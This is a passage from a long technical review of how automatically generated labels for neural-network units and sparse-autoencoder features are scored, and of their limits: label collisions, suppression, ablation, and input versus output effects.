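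He did remove the position shortcut from simulation, by cutting passages from ordinary web text so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere in the passage. The scoring model was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text. Its predictions for 49 features had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations. When each feature got another feature's label, the correlation fell to 0.013, and the best rule based only on position scored 0.015. An open model with eight billion parameters scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with the swapped ones. So automatic scoring can measure something about the label, as long as the test passages don't reveal where the activation is strongest.

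The shortcuts may also affect the size of the scores more than the ranking of features. Jev's average was higher on the Neuronpedia passages, at 0.478, although those passages also differed in length and in the share that were inactive. The 49 features ranked similarly on the two sets of passages (rank correlation 0.73), and a test planned in advance didn't show that the shortcut had changed their order. With one scoring model and 49 features, the test could have missed a modest change.

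### Good labels for untrained networks

Even a score that depends properly on the label may show little about what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied to labels the randomisation test that had revealed flaws in some saliency methods. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the trained weights with random numbers, and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled and scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

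In many settings, fuzzing scores for randomised networks were similar to those for trained ones. Scores fell to about chance in a control condition where each token entered the network as new random noise every time it occurred, so the scoring procedure doesn't give high scores to everything.

The likely reason is that a random network still treats the same word in roughly the same way each time, so an autoencoder can learn a feature that activates on a word such as "Tuesday". The label "the word 'Tuesday'" is then accurate and scores highly, but it doesn't reflect anything the network learned in training. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which would fit more abstract concepts. In randomised networks, features tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens at every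 depth.

Other results are more favourable to the scores. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that automatic scores clearly separated trained single-layer networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found that randomised networks scored relatively low in their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that many concepts in language, unlike in chess, correspond to particular rare words, so those concepts can show up in a network's activations even if it has learned nothing.

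One can also defend the scores as measuring something narrower. A random network does preserve information about its input, and a label that describes this information correctly deserves a good score. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) similarly interpret the result as showing that these scores need not distinguish learned computation from structure that exists without training. This is still a serious limitation for the scaling argument, because someone could label a million features and find a high average score while mostly producing a list of words.

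### Finding the source of a bad score

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, present a visual tool that helps researchers tell whether a low score is the fault of the feature or of its label. Three language models label every feature, and three metrics score each label. A researcher then sorts features into five categories:

| Category | What is wrong | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
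| Well-explained | Nothing: the labels capture the shared pattern | – |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a pattern in the form of words, such as a common ending | Label |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic or tone | Label |
| Noisy activation | The activating passages have no coherent pattern | Feature |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | Feature |

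The distinction matters because a better prompt may fix a label that misses a word ending, but no label can fix a feature that has no pattern. Incoherent splitting is especially hard to find with ordinary scores. If two features each respond to an arbitrary half of the vocabulary of mathematics, both can look sensible until someone compares them.

The tool reduces the time spent reading but doesn't eliminate it. It suggests which features to inspect, the researcher assigns categories to some of them, and a classifier extends those judgements to the rest. Three experts tried it on 16,384 features. Under the cost table's assumptions, looking at each one once would take about 137 hours, so a classifier that needed only a few hundred examples would save nearly all of that time. But the classifier produces another set of automatic labels, which may also be wrong.

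The tool also treats agreement among the three labelling models as a sign that a label is reliable. *DECODE* acknowledges that the models may share biases, so it adds the three metrics. Agreement is also weak evidence because similar labels don't guarantee a stable score. In Van der Ben and colleagues' experiments, labels stayed similar in meaning even when the scores varied a great deal.

### Which comparisons are safe?

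Automatic scores are most trustworthy when they are averaged over many features and everything except what is being compared is held fixed. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran a widely used automatic test of labels five times on one autoencoder, with a different random seed each time. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of only 0.004. If two autoencoders were tested once each, their scores would have to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be unlikely to come from chance in the scoring.

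This can be consistent with the unstable scores of individual features, because averaging cancels much of the random variation. If chance moved each feature's score up or down by 0.1, the average of 1,000 features would typically move by only about 0.003.

A stable average can reveal a large difference in quality, but researchers usually compare small variations on one design. Chanin trained four such variants, each from three random starting points, and couldn't reliably distinguish them by label score because the scores varied too much between training runs of the same variant. Comparing averages from different papers is even riskier, unless the papers used the same dataset, sampling method, labelling model and scoring model.

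Choosing the better of two labels for one feature takes more passages than the usual tests provide. Chen scored 105 labels for 49 features, most of which had two labels. When he split each feature's ten or so passages in half, the best label differed between the halves for between a quarter and a third of the features. Scores from a few passages can still help rule out plainly bad labels, but they don't reliably show which of two similarly good labels is better.

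Testing a label on passages chosen to prove it wrong gives better evidence that it is right. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade a label as weakly supported if it fits only selected activating examples, and moderately supported if it predicts activity on new passages, both activating and non-activating. For strong support, it must also hold up against counterexamples and distinguish its feature from similar ones. These tests don't show what the network uses the feature for. That requires an intervention like the one Huang and colleagues tried on GPT-2 XL.

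A practical compromise is to search all the labels by program and have people check only the hits. If a search of a million labels for words about deception returned 200 features, crowd workers could check those labels for $432. They would catch hits that have nothing to do with deception. But they would never see a feature that responds to deception but is labeled "formal business letters", so the search would still depend on the unchecked labels being accurate.

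## What does a short label leave out?

A label can be accurate and still omit much of what a unit does. "Grass around animals" correctly describes the grass unit, but it doesn't specify whether the unit is active across the whole meadow or only around the hooves, or whether something else in the picture could suppress the activation. The same label might also fit dozens of other units.

### Position and shape

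An activation map shows the size and outline of the active patch at a glance, as in the meadow picture. A label that recorded both would soon be too long to use.

How much the position of a unit's activity matters depends on the layer. After its last block, ResNet-50 averages each activation map into a single number, so position there doesn't affect the classification. In earlier layers, the next layer's filters combine activations at neighbouring positions, so a unit for eyes is more useful for detecting faces if the network can also use where the eyes are. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that their weighted lists of concepts, which treat each image as a whole, work less well for lower layers. They don't consider this a fundamental limit, because the concepts could be applied to parts of images.

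Labels for language models can lose similar information. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary descriptions with labels in a structured language that combines exact strings, forms of a word, categories and contexts. In the study, 24 AI experts were given a feature's label and asked to write phrases that would activate the feature. One feature in GPT-2 activates on days of the week within full sentences. Many participants who saw only the category "days of the week" wrote a single word, such as "Monday", which activated the feature slightly. Participants who saw the description "days of the week indicating specific events" wrote longer phrases that activated it more, although this description doesn't mention sentences either.

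### Weaker activations and other meanings

A label based on exemplars covers only a unit's strongest responses. Oikarinen and Weng describe a unit that responds mostly to birds, but more strongly to some kinds than to others. "Birds" is a correct label, but nobody could use it to predict which of two birds will activate the unit more.

Exemplars leave out more of a unit's effect on the network's predictions in early layers than in late ones. In the last block of ResNet-50, the 10% of images that activate a unit most strongly account for 39% of that effect. In the first layer, they account for only 12%, barely more than the 10% expected if every image mattered equally.

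A label can cover a polysemantic unit with only a few meanings by joining them with "or". Boggust and colleagues give the example of a feature for clothing or the name Ernest. For a less coherent feature, the label was a long list that included "by", an opening bracket, "last", "then" and an arrow. A reader can tell from this list that the feature has no single meaning, but can't predict what else will activate it.

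Another approach is to exclude such units. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instructs a judging model to reject features that mix unrelated meanings, and to accept a list of terms only if they describe one property. Keeping only the features that pass would produce tidier labels, but a search of those labels would miss the features that failed.

### Concepts that suppress a unit

A unit can also respond to the absence of a concept. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a unit encodes this absence if adding the concept to an input lowers the unit's activation.

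One example is a small network trained to tell whether an image contains a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" has a positive connection to a channel that detects red and blue pixels, and a negative connection to one that detects green. The output's exemplars show red and blue pixels, so somebody would probably label it "red and blue pixels". That label omits green, the only colour that matters to the task.

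An ordinary heatmap doesn't solve this problem, because a saliency map of an exemplar can highlight only what is in the picture. Hesse and colleagues therefore find the image patches that activate a unit least. They use the unit's value before the network replaces negative numbers with zero, because after that step a strongly suppressed unit looks the same as an inactive one. For an output such as "Irish setter", they also compute saliency maps on photographs of other classes, where a spaniel's snout can appear with a negative value, as evidence against the answer.

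To check whether these patches suppress units in ordinary image classifiers, they took the 100 images that most activate each unit in a late layer. They covered a random corner of each image with a patch of 48 by 48 pixels and measured the average activation again:

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
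| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The least activating patches reduced the average by 68% in VGG19 and 83% in ResNet-50, compared with about a tenth for random patches. Covering part of the image can't explain a difference that large. In several examples, a class suppressed a channel that responds to a similar class. For instance, Leonbergers suppress a Border Collie channel. This may help the network separate similar breeds, though the evidence for that comes from inspecting examples.

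Logical formulas with NOT don't show which concepts suppress a unit. In Mu and Andreas's formulas, "NOT blue" means only that the unit's active region tends not to overlap with blue areas. When Hesse and colleagues inserted the excluded concepts, activations fell hardly more than when they inserted random patches.

A bias can remain if people overlook that a network uses the absence of a feature as evidence. Researchers trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant one did. The usual remedy trains the network to ignore the patch when computing the "benign" output, but the network could still treat the absence of a patch as evidence that a lesion was malignant. When the researchers put patches beside malignant lesions, the network recognised only 17% of them as malignant. Extending the remedy to the "malignant"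 output raised this to 43%, far below the 88% it achieved on malignant lesions without patches.

A labelling program could also describe a unit's least activating patches and store a second label, such as "suppressed by Leonbergers". This would roughly double the computation needed for labelling.

### One label, many units

Even a label that omits nothing important about one unit may fail to distinguish it from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, uses the term "descriptive collision" for several distinct units sharing one label. He examined 722 sparse autoencoder features from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, that an expert had labelled by hand, usually in three words or fewer. (His counts for the two models, 470 and 277, add up to more than 722, and the single duplicate he mentions doesn't explain the difference.)

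The 722 features have only 235 different labels. Although 129 labels apply to just one feature each, 82% of the features share their label with at least one other, and 101 are labeled "plural nouns". That label omits differences recorded in the expert's notes. Some of the 101 features are active in algebra or scientific text, one is active in several languages, and others predict words such as "are" and "were".

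McCann measures the loss in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates, so identifying one feature out of *N* takes log₂ *N* bits. For 722 features, that is 9.50 bits. If *n* features share a label, someone who has read it still needs log₂ *n* bits to identify the right one. The average remaining uncertainty is

Σ (*n* / *N*) log₂ *n*

where the sum runs over the 235 labels. "Plural nouns" contributes (101 / 722) × log₂ 101 = 0.93 bits, while a label that belongs to only one feature contributes nothing. The total is 2.85 bits, so a label supplies 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits on average, or 70% of what is needed. Since 2 to the power of 2.85 is about 7.2, a reader is left with roughly seven candidates. (This is a geometric average. The actual number ranges from one to 101.)

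The loss is only partly due to having too few labels. If all 235 labels were equally common, each would apply to about three features, and the loss would still be 1.62 bits. The other 1.23 bits are lost because a few labels are used very often. The label "plural nouns" alone accounts for about a third of the total loss.

### Would other features share labels as often?

These features come from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a study by Marks and colleagues that included narrow grammatical tasks, so they aren't a typical sample. Thirteen of the fifteen most common labels contain the word "singular" or "plural". A random sample of 722 features would probably cover more topics and share fewer labels.

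Pooling the two models also inflates the sharing slightly. Labels supply 61.8% of the necessary bits for Gemma alone and 80.9% for Pythia alone. On average, about 2.7 bits are still missing, compared with 2.85 for the pooled set.

Researchers also don't have to identify a unit from its label alone, since they usually know where it is in the network. The 101 "plural nouns" features are spread across 18 combinations of layer and component, so each combination has between five and six candidates on average. But location doesn't help distinguish the ten features labelled "she", which are all in the same layer and component.

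Some sharing of labels may be informative. If a network carries the information that a noun is plural through several layers, the features that carry it should have the same label. McCann accepts this possibility but doesn't estimate how much of the sharing it explains.

McCann's proof covers only the case where two features share a label and activate on exactly the same test passages. A detection test then gives them the same score, but it also offers no evidence of a difference that a better label could describe. When the features activate on different passages, their scores can differ. For example, the label "plural nouns" would score badly for a feature that activates only in algebra, because many of the passages where it is inactive would also contain plural nouns. McCann expects scores to be similar in practice because features with the same label should have similar activity, but he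 doesn't measure this.

He also expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often as human ones, but he hasn't tested this. By his measure, they could easily collide less often. Boggust and colleagues had a language model describe the same features repeatedly from different samples of text, and one common method never produced the same description twice. Such descriptions could include almost no exact duplicates and so appear to identify nearly every feature, even if a hundred of them were different ways of writing "plural nouns".

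### Telling a unit from its neighbours

McCann proposes a test that doesn't depend on exact wording. Discrimination scoring measures whether a label helps a model tell a feature from similar ones:

1. A program finds the eight features whose activity overlaps most with that of the feature being tested. Overlap is the number of passages that activate both features, divided by the number that activate at least one.
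2. For each neighbour, it selects four pairs of passages. One passage in each pair activates only the tested feature, and the other activates only the neighbour.
3. A language model reads the tested feature's label and estimates how likely each passage is to activate that feature.
4. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher estimate to the correct passage.

Suppose that a feature responds to plural nouns in algebra and its neighbour responds to plural nouns in physics. A test pair might contain the passages "both matrices are invertible" and "the electrons repel each other". With the label "plural nouns", the model can only guess which passage activates the first feature, so the score should be about 0.5. With "plural nouns in algebra", it should choose the first passage.

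The test requires passages that activate each feature without the other, so it can't compare two features with identical activity, as in McCann's proof. It also can't compare a general feature for plural nouns with a specific one for plural nouns in algebra if the general feature is active whenever the specific one is.

Discrimination scoring needs 64 judgements per label, two for each of 32 pairs, while the detection test priced earlier used 100. At the same price per judgement, it would cost about $0.0038 per label, or $3,800 for a million. McCann instead estimates the cost at roughly 32 times that of a single detection score, because there are 32 pairs. The price would be higher if the model had to process the label and instructions again for every passage, and finding the neighbours costs extra. The score is also noisy with only 32 pairs. Random guessing would score below 0.41 or above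 0.59 about a third of the time.

The choice of neighbours could matter more than the price. Researchers can compare two features by when they are active or by their directions. A feature's direction is the pattern of numbers it adds when the autoencoder reconstructs a layer. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that these measures can disagree completely. Two features can have the same direction but never be active together, or always be active together but have unrelated directions. The proof uses constructed examples, so it doesn't show how often this happens in real networks.

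In one of their models, a feature splits into parts that share a direction but activate on separate inputs. If "plural nouns" split into an algebra part and a cookery part, both might keep the original label. Their activity wouldn't overlap, so a program that chooses neighbours by overlap would be unlikely to compare them, but one that chooses by direction would find the pair. McCann conjectures that different ways of choosing neighbours would rank labels similarly, but he hasn't run discrimination scoring with any of them.

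He also suggests dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label, which needs no extra judgements. For "plural nouns", this would lower the score from 0.95 to 0.009. But it penalises sharing even when the sharing is informative, and a trivial change of wording would remove the penalty.

### Longer labels, more labels or weighted lists

Longer descriptions have room for details such as "in algebra", but they don't always include the right ones. In Boggust and colleagues' tests, the structured labels were about as accurate as the descriptions from the wordiest method, with a median length of 41 characters compared with 139. For 9 of the 12 features in the study with experts, people who saw the structured labels were at least as good at separating phrases that activate the feature from near misses.

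Extra detail sometimes misled people. One feature activates on the words "expected to", but its long description added that the phrase indicates anticipation or prediction. A participant therefore thought that a sentence merely mentioning the phrase wouldn't activate the feature, but it did, strongly. On the other hand, the structured label for a feature that activates on famous musicians' names was just the category "musician", which wrongly suggests that "guitarist" would activate it strongly. All 12 features in the study had accurate labels of both kinds, so the study can't show which kind is safer when the labeller makes a mistake.

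Storing several labels per unit suits polysemantic units better than storing one. McCann mentions an agent by Han and colleagues that keeps multiple explanations for each feature. With separate labels for cats and cars, a unit would appear in searches for either. Many other units could still have the same two labels, so this doesn't prevent collisions.

Weighted lists can also record several meanings, along with how strongly the unit responds to each. To test how much of a unit's behaviour their lists preserve, Oikarinen and Weng replaced its real activations with ones predicted from the list and measured how the network's errors changed. A score of 0 means the predictions did no better than using the unit's average activation for every image, and 1 means they were perfect. On ResNet-50, single labels from CLIP-Dissect scored 0.02 and the lists scored 0.07, so even the lists lost most of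 the unit's effect.

More distinctive labels make it harder to count units of the same kind. If every unit had a unique label, McCann's measure would be a perfect 100%, but a program counting identical labels would find one unit of each kind. Boggust and colleagues describe two features in different layers of Gemma that both activate on the word "Advertisement". The features' ordinary descriptions were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", but their structured labels were identical. This match is useful because a program could group the features and flag them as possibly redundant, but it counts as a collision under McCann's definition.

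Structured labels don't completely solve the counting problem. When Boggust and colleagues repeated the labelling with different samples of text, they got the same structured label for a feature only 33.6% of the time.

A program can also count words within longer descriptions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) did this to compare stable and unstable features. Stable features tend to reappear when researchers train another autoencoder from a different random start, and unstable ones don't. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4.1% and 32.0%. The difference suggests that unstable features respond more often to fragments of words. But a description may use "phrase" to refer to a grammatical construction or to introduce a quotation, and a word count doesn't distinguish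 between these uses.

Storing both a short label and a full description, as the agent in *AnyBottle* does, lets a program count the labels and a person read the descriptions to check whether the units in a group belong together.

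## Can labels measure how common a concept is and how much the network depends on it?

If every unit has a short label, a program can count the units labeled with a concept, switch them all off, and measure how the output changes. But the results depend on how accurate the labels are, and "common" and "depends on" can each mean more than one thing.

### Two frequencies and two sensitivities

A concept's frequency can be measured across units or across inputs. Unit frequency is the share of a network's units that have the concept's label. If 10 of 2,000 units are labeled "grass around animals", that label's unit frequency is 0.5%. Input frequency is the share of inputs in a dataset that activate at least one of those units. It depends on the dataset, and might be 4% for holiday photographs and 60% for farm photographs. The two measures can rank concepts differently. A network could have one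 sky unit active on a third of all photographs and eighty dog-breed units each active on one in a thousand, so dogs would have the higher unit frequency but sky would have the higher input frequency.

Neither frequency shows whether the network uses the concept. That requires a measure of concept sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the units with a label change. The most direct method is ablation:

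ablation effect = average of [output − output with the units set to zero]

The output might be the probability that the network assigns to "pasture", averaged over many photographs. The other method uses the gradient, the slope of the output as a unit's activation rises slightly. Multiplying the two numbers estimates the ablation effect without ablating anything:

estimated effect = activation × gradient

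If the grass unit has an activation of 4 on the meadow picture and each extra point adds 0.05 to the probability of "pasture", setting the unit to zero should lower that probability by about 0.2. This estimate takes little compute because one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every unit, whereas ablating 2,000 units one at a time takes 2,000 extra runs per photograph.

The estimate can be badly wrong when the relation isn't a straight line. If the probability stays at 0.9 for any activation above 1 and falls to 0.3 at zero, the gradient at an activation of 4 is zero, so the estimated change is zero, but ablation lowers the probability by 0.6. In practice, the gradient usually predicts at least the direction of the change correctly. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) ablated single sparse autoencoder features in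 versions of GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. When the ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91–97% of cases.

Ablation can miss a feature that the network uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the network may still manage without the feature because another route carries the same information. Labels can help here, since a program can find all the units labelled "grass" and ablate them together, but this only works if every unit that carries information about grass has that label.

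### Which kinds of unit does a classifier need?

Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to describe the units of ResNet18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and then used the descriptions to rank the units in seven ways. Four rankings were based on the number of nouns, verbs, adjectives or prepositions, and the other three on the description's length, the depth of its grammatical structure and the difference in meaning between its two most dissimilar words. For each ranking, they ablated the highest-scoring units first, 2% of the network at a time, and measured accuracy after every step. They also ablated units in five random orders for comparison.

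Accuracy fell faster when Hernandez and colleagues removed units described with many adjectives or prepositions than when they removed random units or units described with many nouns. They conclude that units for attributes and spatial relations are relatively important. Removing units whose descriptions contain very dissimilar words reduced accuracy much less than removing random units.

Units labeled with adjectives are most common in early layers, those labeled with prepositions in middle layers, and those labeled with very dissimilar words in late layers.

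That distribution suggests another explanation for the ablation results. Later layers depend on the output of early layers, so damage near the input spreads through the whole network. About half of the roughly 1,000 units are in the last block, so a random order takes about half its units from there, while a ranking by adjectives takes more from the early layers. Units described with adjectives may therefore look important because of where they are rather than what they detect. A comparison with random units from the same layers could separate the two explanations, but the random orders drew from the whole network.

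The rankings also depend on how MILAN words its descriptions. One of the first units removed for its adjectives had the description "Purple, red and blue fluorescent blue and purple objects", which would have scored lower without the repeated colors.

A unit with a small average effect can still contribute to errors. One unit was described by the dissimilar words "animals, vehicles, and vases". When Hernandez and colleagues pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the network classified the photograph as an amphibian. Ablating that unit might hardly change accuracy on ordinary photographs, because they rarely contain such combinations.

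### Face units in networks trained on blurred faces

Some researchers blur the faces in a training set to protect people's privacy. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether classifiers trained on such a dataset still develop units for faces. They labelled units in 12 classifiers trained on ImageNet with blurred faces, and in the same 12 designs trained on the original photographs. They searched the labels for face words and checked every hit by hand, using unblurred photographs.

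Training on blurred faces reduced the number of face units by a third, from 213 in the ordinary networks to 142. Several of the remaining units seemed to prefer women's faces or Asian faces, although they also responded to other faces.

A count of units shows that the networks can detect faces, but not that their classifications depend on detecting them. Ablating the 142 units would have tested this dependence.

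### Removing units that detect written words

In their third application, Hernandez and colleagues did connect labels to a change in behaviour. They trained a new ResNet18 on ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 photographs each, and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half the photographs. The network could therefore classify many of them correctly using the text. Each test photograph had a random, usually wrong, class name in the corner. The network classified 58.8% of these correctly, compared with 69.9% of similar photographs without text.

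A search for "text", "word" and "letter" returned 300 of the 1,024 units that MILAN had labelled. Hernandez and colleagues ablated each one separately and measured accuracy on photographs like those used in training. They then removed the units cumulatively, starting with the one that mattered least.

Removing 13 units raised accuracy on the misleading photographs by 4.9 percentage points, to 63.7%, recovering about 44% of the loss. Sorting all 1,024 units in the same way, without using the labels, raised accuracy by less than one point. So the labels contributed something beyond the sorting, but the comparison somewhat favors the labels, because units that do almost nothing will come first in a ranking of the whole network, and removing those can't help much. A harder comparison would use 300 units that don't detect text but matter about as much to accuracy.

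Hernandez and colleagues also chose the figure of 13 by checking accuracy on the misleading photographs, which someone repairing a real network usually wouldn't have. With only ordinary validation photographs, they would have stopped after eight units and gained 3.1 percentage points, or 31 more correct answers on a test set of 1,000 photographs. These results come from a single trained network.

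The 300 text units were also far too many to delete. The labels narrowed the search, and ablation then identified the few units that could be deleted without much harm.

### How labelling errors spread

In the blurred-face study, people checked the hits by hand. Without that step, most of the face labels could be wrong. In a hypothetical network of 1,000 units, 20 detect faces. The labelling method finds 80% of these and wrongly gives a face label to 2% of the other 980. It therefore labels 16 face units correctly and about 20 other units incorrectly, so only about 45% of the units with a face label detect faces.

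The false positives outnumber the correct labels, as with the crowd workers' votes on rare concepts. A false positive rate of 2% is plausible, since a search for "head" or "eyes" would also return units that detect dogs' heads.

Now suppose that each face unit adds 0.5 percentage points to the network's accuracy on photographs of people, that each other unit adds 0.1 points, and that the effects simply add up:

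| Quantity | True value | Value from the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Face units | 20 | 36 |
| Share of all units | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Accuracy lost by ablating them, in points | 10 | 10 |
| Accuracy lost per unit, in points | 0.50 | 0.28 |

The total loss of 10 points is correct only by luck. Ablating the labelled units removes 16 face units, which account for 8 points, and 20 unrelated units, which account for the other 2. Four face units are still working. A researcher would overestimate how much of the network faces take up and underestimate how much each face unit matters.

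Redundancy could make the result much worse. If any four face units are enough to recognise a face, the four that the labelling method missed would preserve that ability. The ablation would then show a loss of only about 2 points, all from removing units unrelated to faces, and the researcher might conclude that the network hardly depends on faces.

Labeling errors also distort comparisons between networks. If a second network has 10 face units, half as many as the first, 8 of them and about 20 other units would get the label. The count would fall by only 22%, from 36 to 28.

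A formula can correct the count if the error rates are known:

true share = (labelled share − false rate) / (share found − false rate)

For the first network, this gives (0.0356 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.02, which is right. But the correction is very sensitive to the false rate. If the real rate were 1%, about 26 units would carry the label, and a researcher who assumed 2% would estimate 7 face units instead of 20.

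Checking the hits is safer. At 30 seconds per unit, looking at the exemplars of 36 units takes 18 minutes, compared with more than eight hours for all 1,000. The check would leave 16 face units in one network and 8 in the other, so the ratio would be correct even though both counts are too low. The drop from 213 to 142 is more believable than an unchecked count for the same reason, provided MILAN misses about the same share of face units in both kinds of network. Units trained on blurred faces might be less typical and therefore easier to miss, in which case blurring removed fewer units than the counts indicate.

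### Following concepts through training

Labels can also show how a network changes while it learns. In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) used CLIP-Dissect to label a ResNet-18's units at several points in its training on photographs of scenes. They counted a unit as interpretable if its match with its best label exceeded a threshold, and then sorted the interpretable units into materials, objects, scenes, textures, colours and parts.

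After one pass through the training data, the units detected lines, patterns and textures, and no interpretable unit was labeled with an object or a scene. Object and scene labels appeared later, mostly in the deepest layer the researchers examined. A gallery of heatmaps could in principle show the same development, but following that layer's 512 units through all 40 passes would mean looking at 20,480 sets of exemplars, which would take about 170 hours at 30 seconds each.

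Khan and colleagues also condense the labels into one number for how many different concepts the units cover. Each concept word has a word vector, and each unit gets an average of its matching words' vectors, weighted towards the best matches. The program finds the distance from each concept to the nearest unit and averages these distances. A low average means most concepts have a unit nearby. The average was 0.38 for the normally trained network and 0.47 for one trained with such a high learning rate that its accuracy reached only 3%.

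Counts were more informative in a comparison of two training methods. Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand tiny changes to its inputs that are designed to mislead it. In a late layer, a normally trained network had 15 units for dogs, 11 for cars, 10 for cats and only 2 for colours. An adversarially trained network had 1 for dogs, 3 for cars, 3 for cats and 30 for colours. It also classified only 83% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 94% for the normally trained network. Khan and colleagues suggest that losing units for higher-level concepts may be a significant cause of the drop. That is plausible, because tiny changes to a picture affect its overall colour less than its fine detail. But they didn't ablate or restore any units to test this explanation, so the counts support it but don't establish it.

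More interpretable units don't necessarily make a better network. When Khan and colleagues rewarded networks during training for covering more concepts, ResNet-18 went from 106 to 148 interpretable units on average and gained about 0.9 points of accuracy. The larger ResNet-50 dropped from 544 interpretable units to 361, while its accuracy stayed about the same. These counts depend on the threshold, but moderate changes to it left the broad differences between layers intact, so comparisons at one threshold are more reliable than the counts themselves.

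### Ruling out coincidence

With enough units and concepts, some will match by chance. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) present a tool that tests for such chance matches. They tried it on TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, using records from a hospital's emergency department. The concepts were diagnoses, such as heart failure, that the hospital had already recorded for each patient, so nobody had to interpret exemplars to produce a label.

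The tool calculates the normalised mutual information between each unit and each diagnosis, which measures how much knowing the unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis. Knauer and colleagues call this score "saliency", but it is unrelated to saliency maps. The tool also calculates selectivity, which is the unit's score for one diagnosis divided by the sum of its scores for all diagnoses. A unit that is equally informative about a hundred diagnoses has a selectivity of 0.01 for each.

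TabPFN has 192 units of the type examined in each of 24 layers, or 4,608 in total. Pairing each unit with each of 660 diagnoses and groups of diagnoses gives about three million pairs. Even if no unit were related to any diagnosis, about 150,000 pairs would pass a 5% significance test by chance. The tool therefore shuffles the diagnoses among the patients many times, which breaks any real connection, and records the strongest result from each shuffle. A pair passes only if its result in the unshuffled data is stronger than nearly all of these.

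Fewer than 1% of the units passed. One, in the first layer, responds to a group of fluid and electrolyte disorders but much less to dehydration and similar conditions, even though the input table puts both in one column. Another, near the end of the network, responds to diseases of the circulatory system in general.

A heatmap over a patient's record could highlight the columns that affected a unit, but it couldn't show whether the connection is stronger than chance. The test also has limits. Selectivity values from different concept lists aren't comparable, because selectivity tends to be higher when the list is short. A significant pair shows only an association, since Knauer and colleagues didn't change any units to see whether TabPFN's predictions depended on them.

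### What activates a unit and what the unit does

Huang and colleagues' interventions on GPT-2 XL gave one reason to doubt that a label for what activates a unit also describes the unit's effect on the output. Later work on sparse autoencoder features gives several more.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the input and output roles of features in Gemma 2 separately. For each feature, they found the twenty tokens that its direction should make more likely in the model's output. The feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. Its output score measures how likely the model becomes to produce a token from the list when the researchers steer it by raising the feature's activation.

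Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third showed the opposite pattern. One early feature activates on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering with it had no useful effect, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school" over and over. A late feature with an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81 made the model write coherently about hair. Someone who searched activation-based labels for "hair" might never find it. Paulo and colleagues likewise found a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation, although no simple description fits the inputs that activate it.

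Choosing features by output score improved steering. On a published benchmark, Arad and colleagues' best filter raised the steering score to about three times what the benchmark's creators had reported for sparse autoencoders. Part of that gain came from other differences in procedure, because Arad and colleagues' unfiltered features already scored higher than the published ones. The filter improved on those unfiltered features by 86% in one layer and 21% in another.

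Guo and colleagues give an example of how misleading association can be. Gemma 2 completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. A statistical method ranked features by how closely their activations were associated with the answer. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, but ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers picked this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Their larger comparison is better evidence of that. Predictions based on association got the direction of an ablation's effect right in only 17–35% of cases, which is worse than a coin toss. This is probably because the method used only the last token and so predicted no effect for features active earlier in the sentence.

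They also prove that more data of the same kind won't necessarily solve the problem. An ablation can create a combination of activations that no ordinary input produces, so two networks could behave identically on every input in a probing dataset and still respond differently to the ablation. A label based on exemplars relies on the same kind of evidence, so it can't establish what an ablation will do. The network's gradients can provide the missing information.

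### Describing the output

Some features need two descriptions, one for what activates them and one for what they make the network more likely to output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates on sentences about competition in business and finance and makes words about war more likely. The combination suggests phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A count based only on what activates each unit would include this feature under business but not under war.

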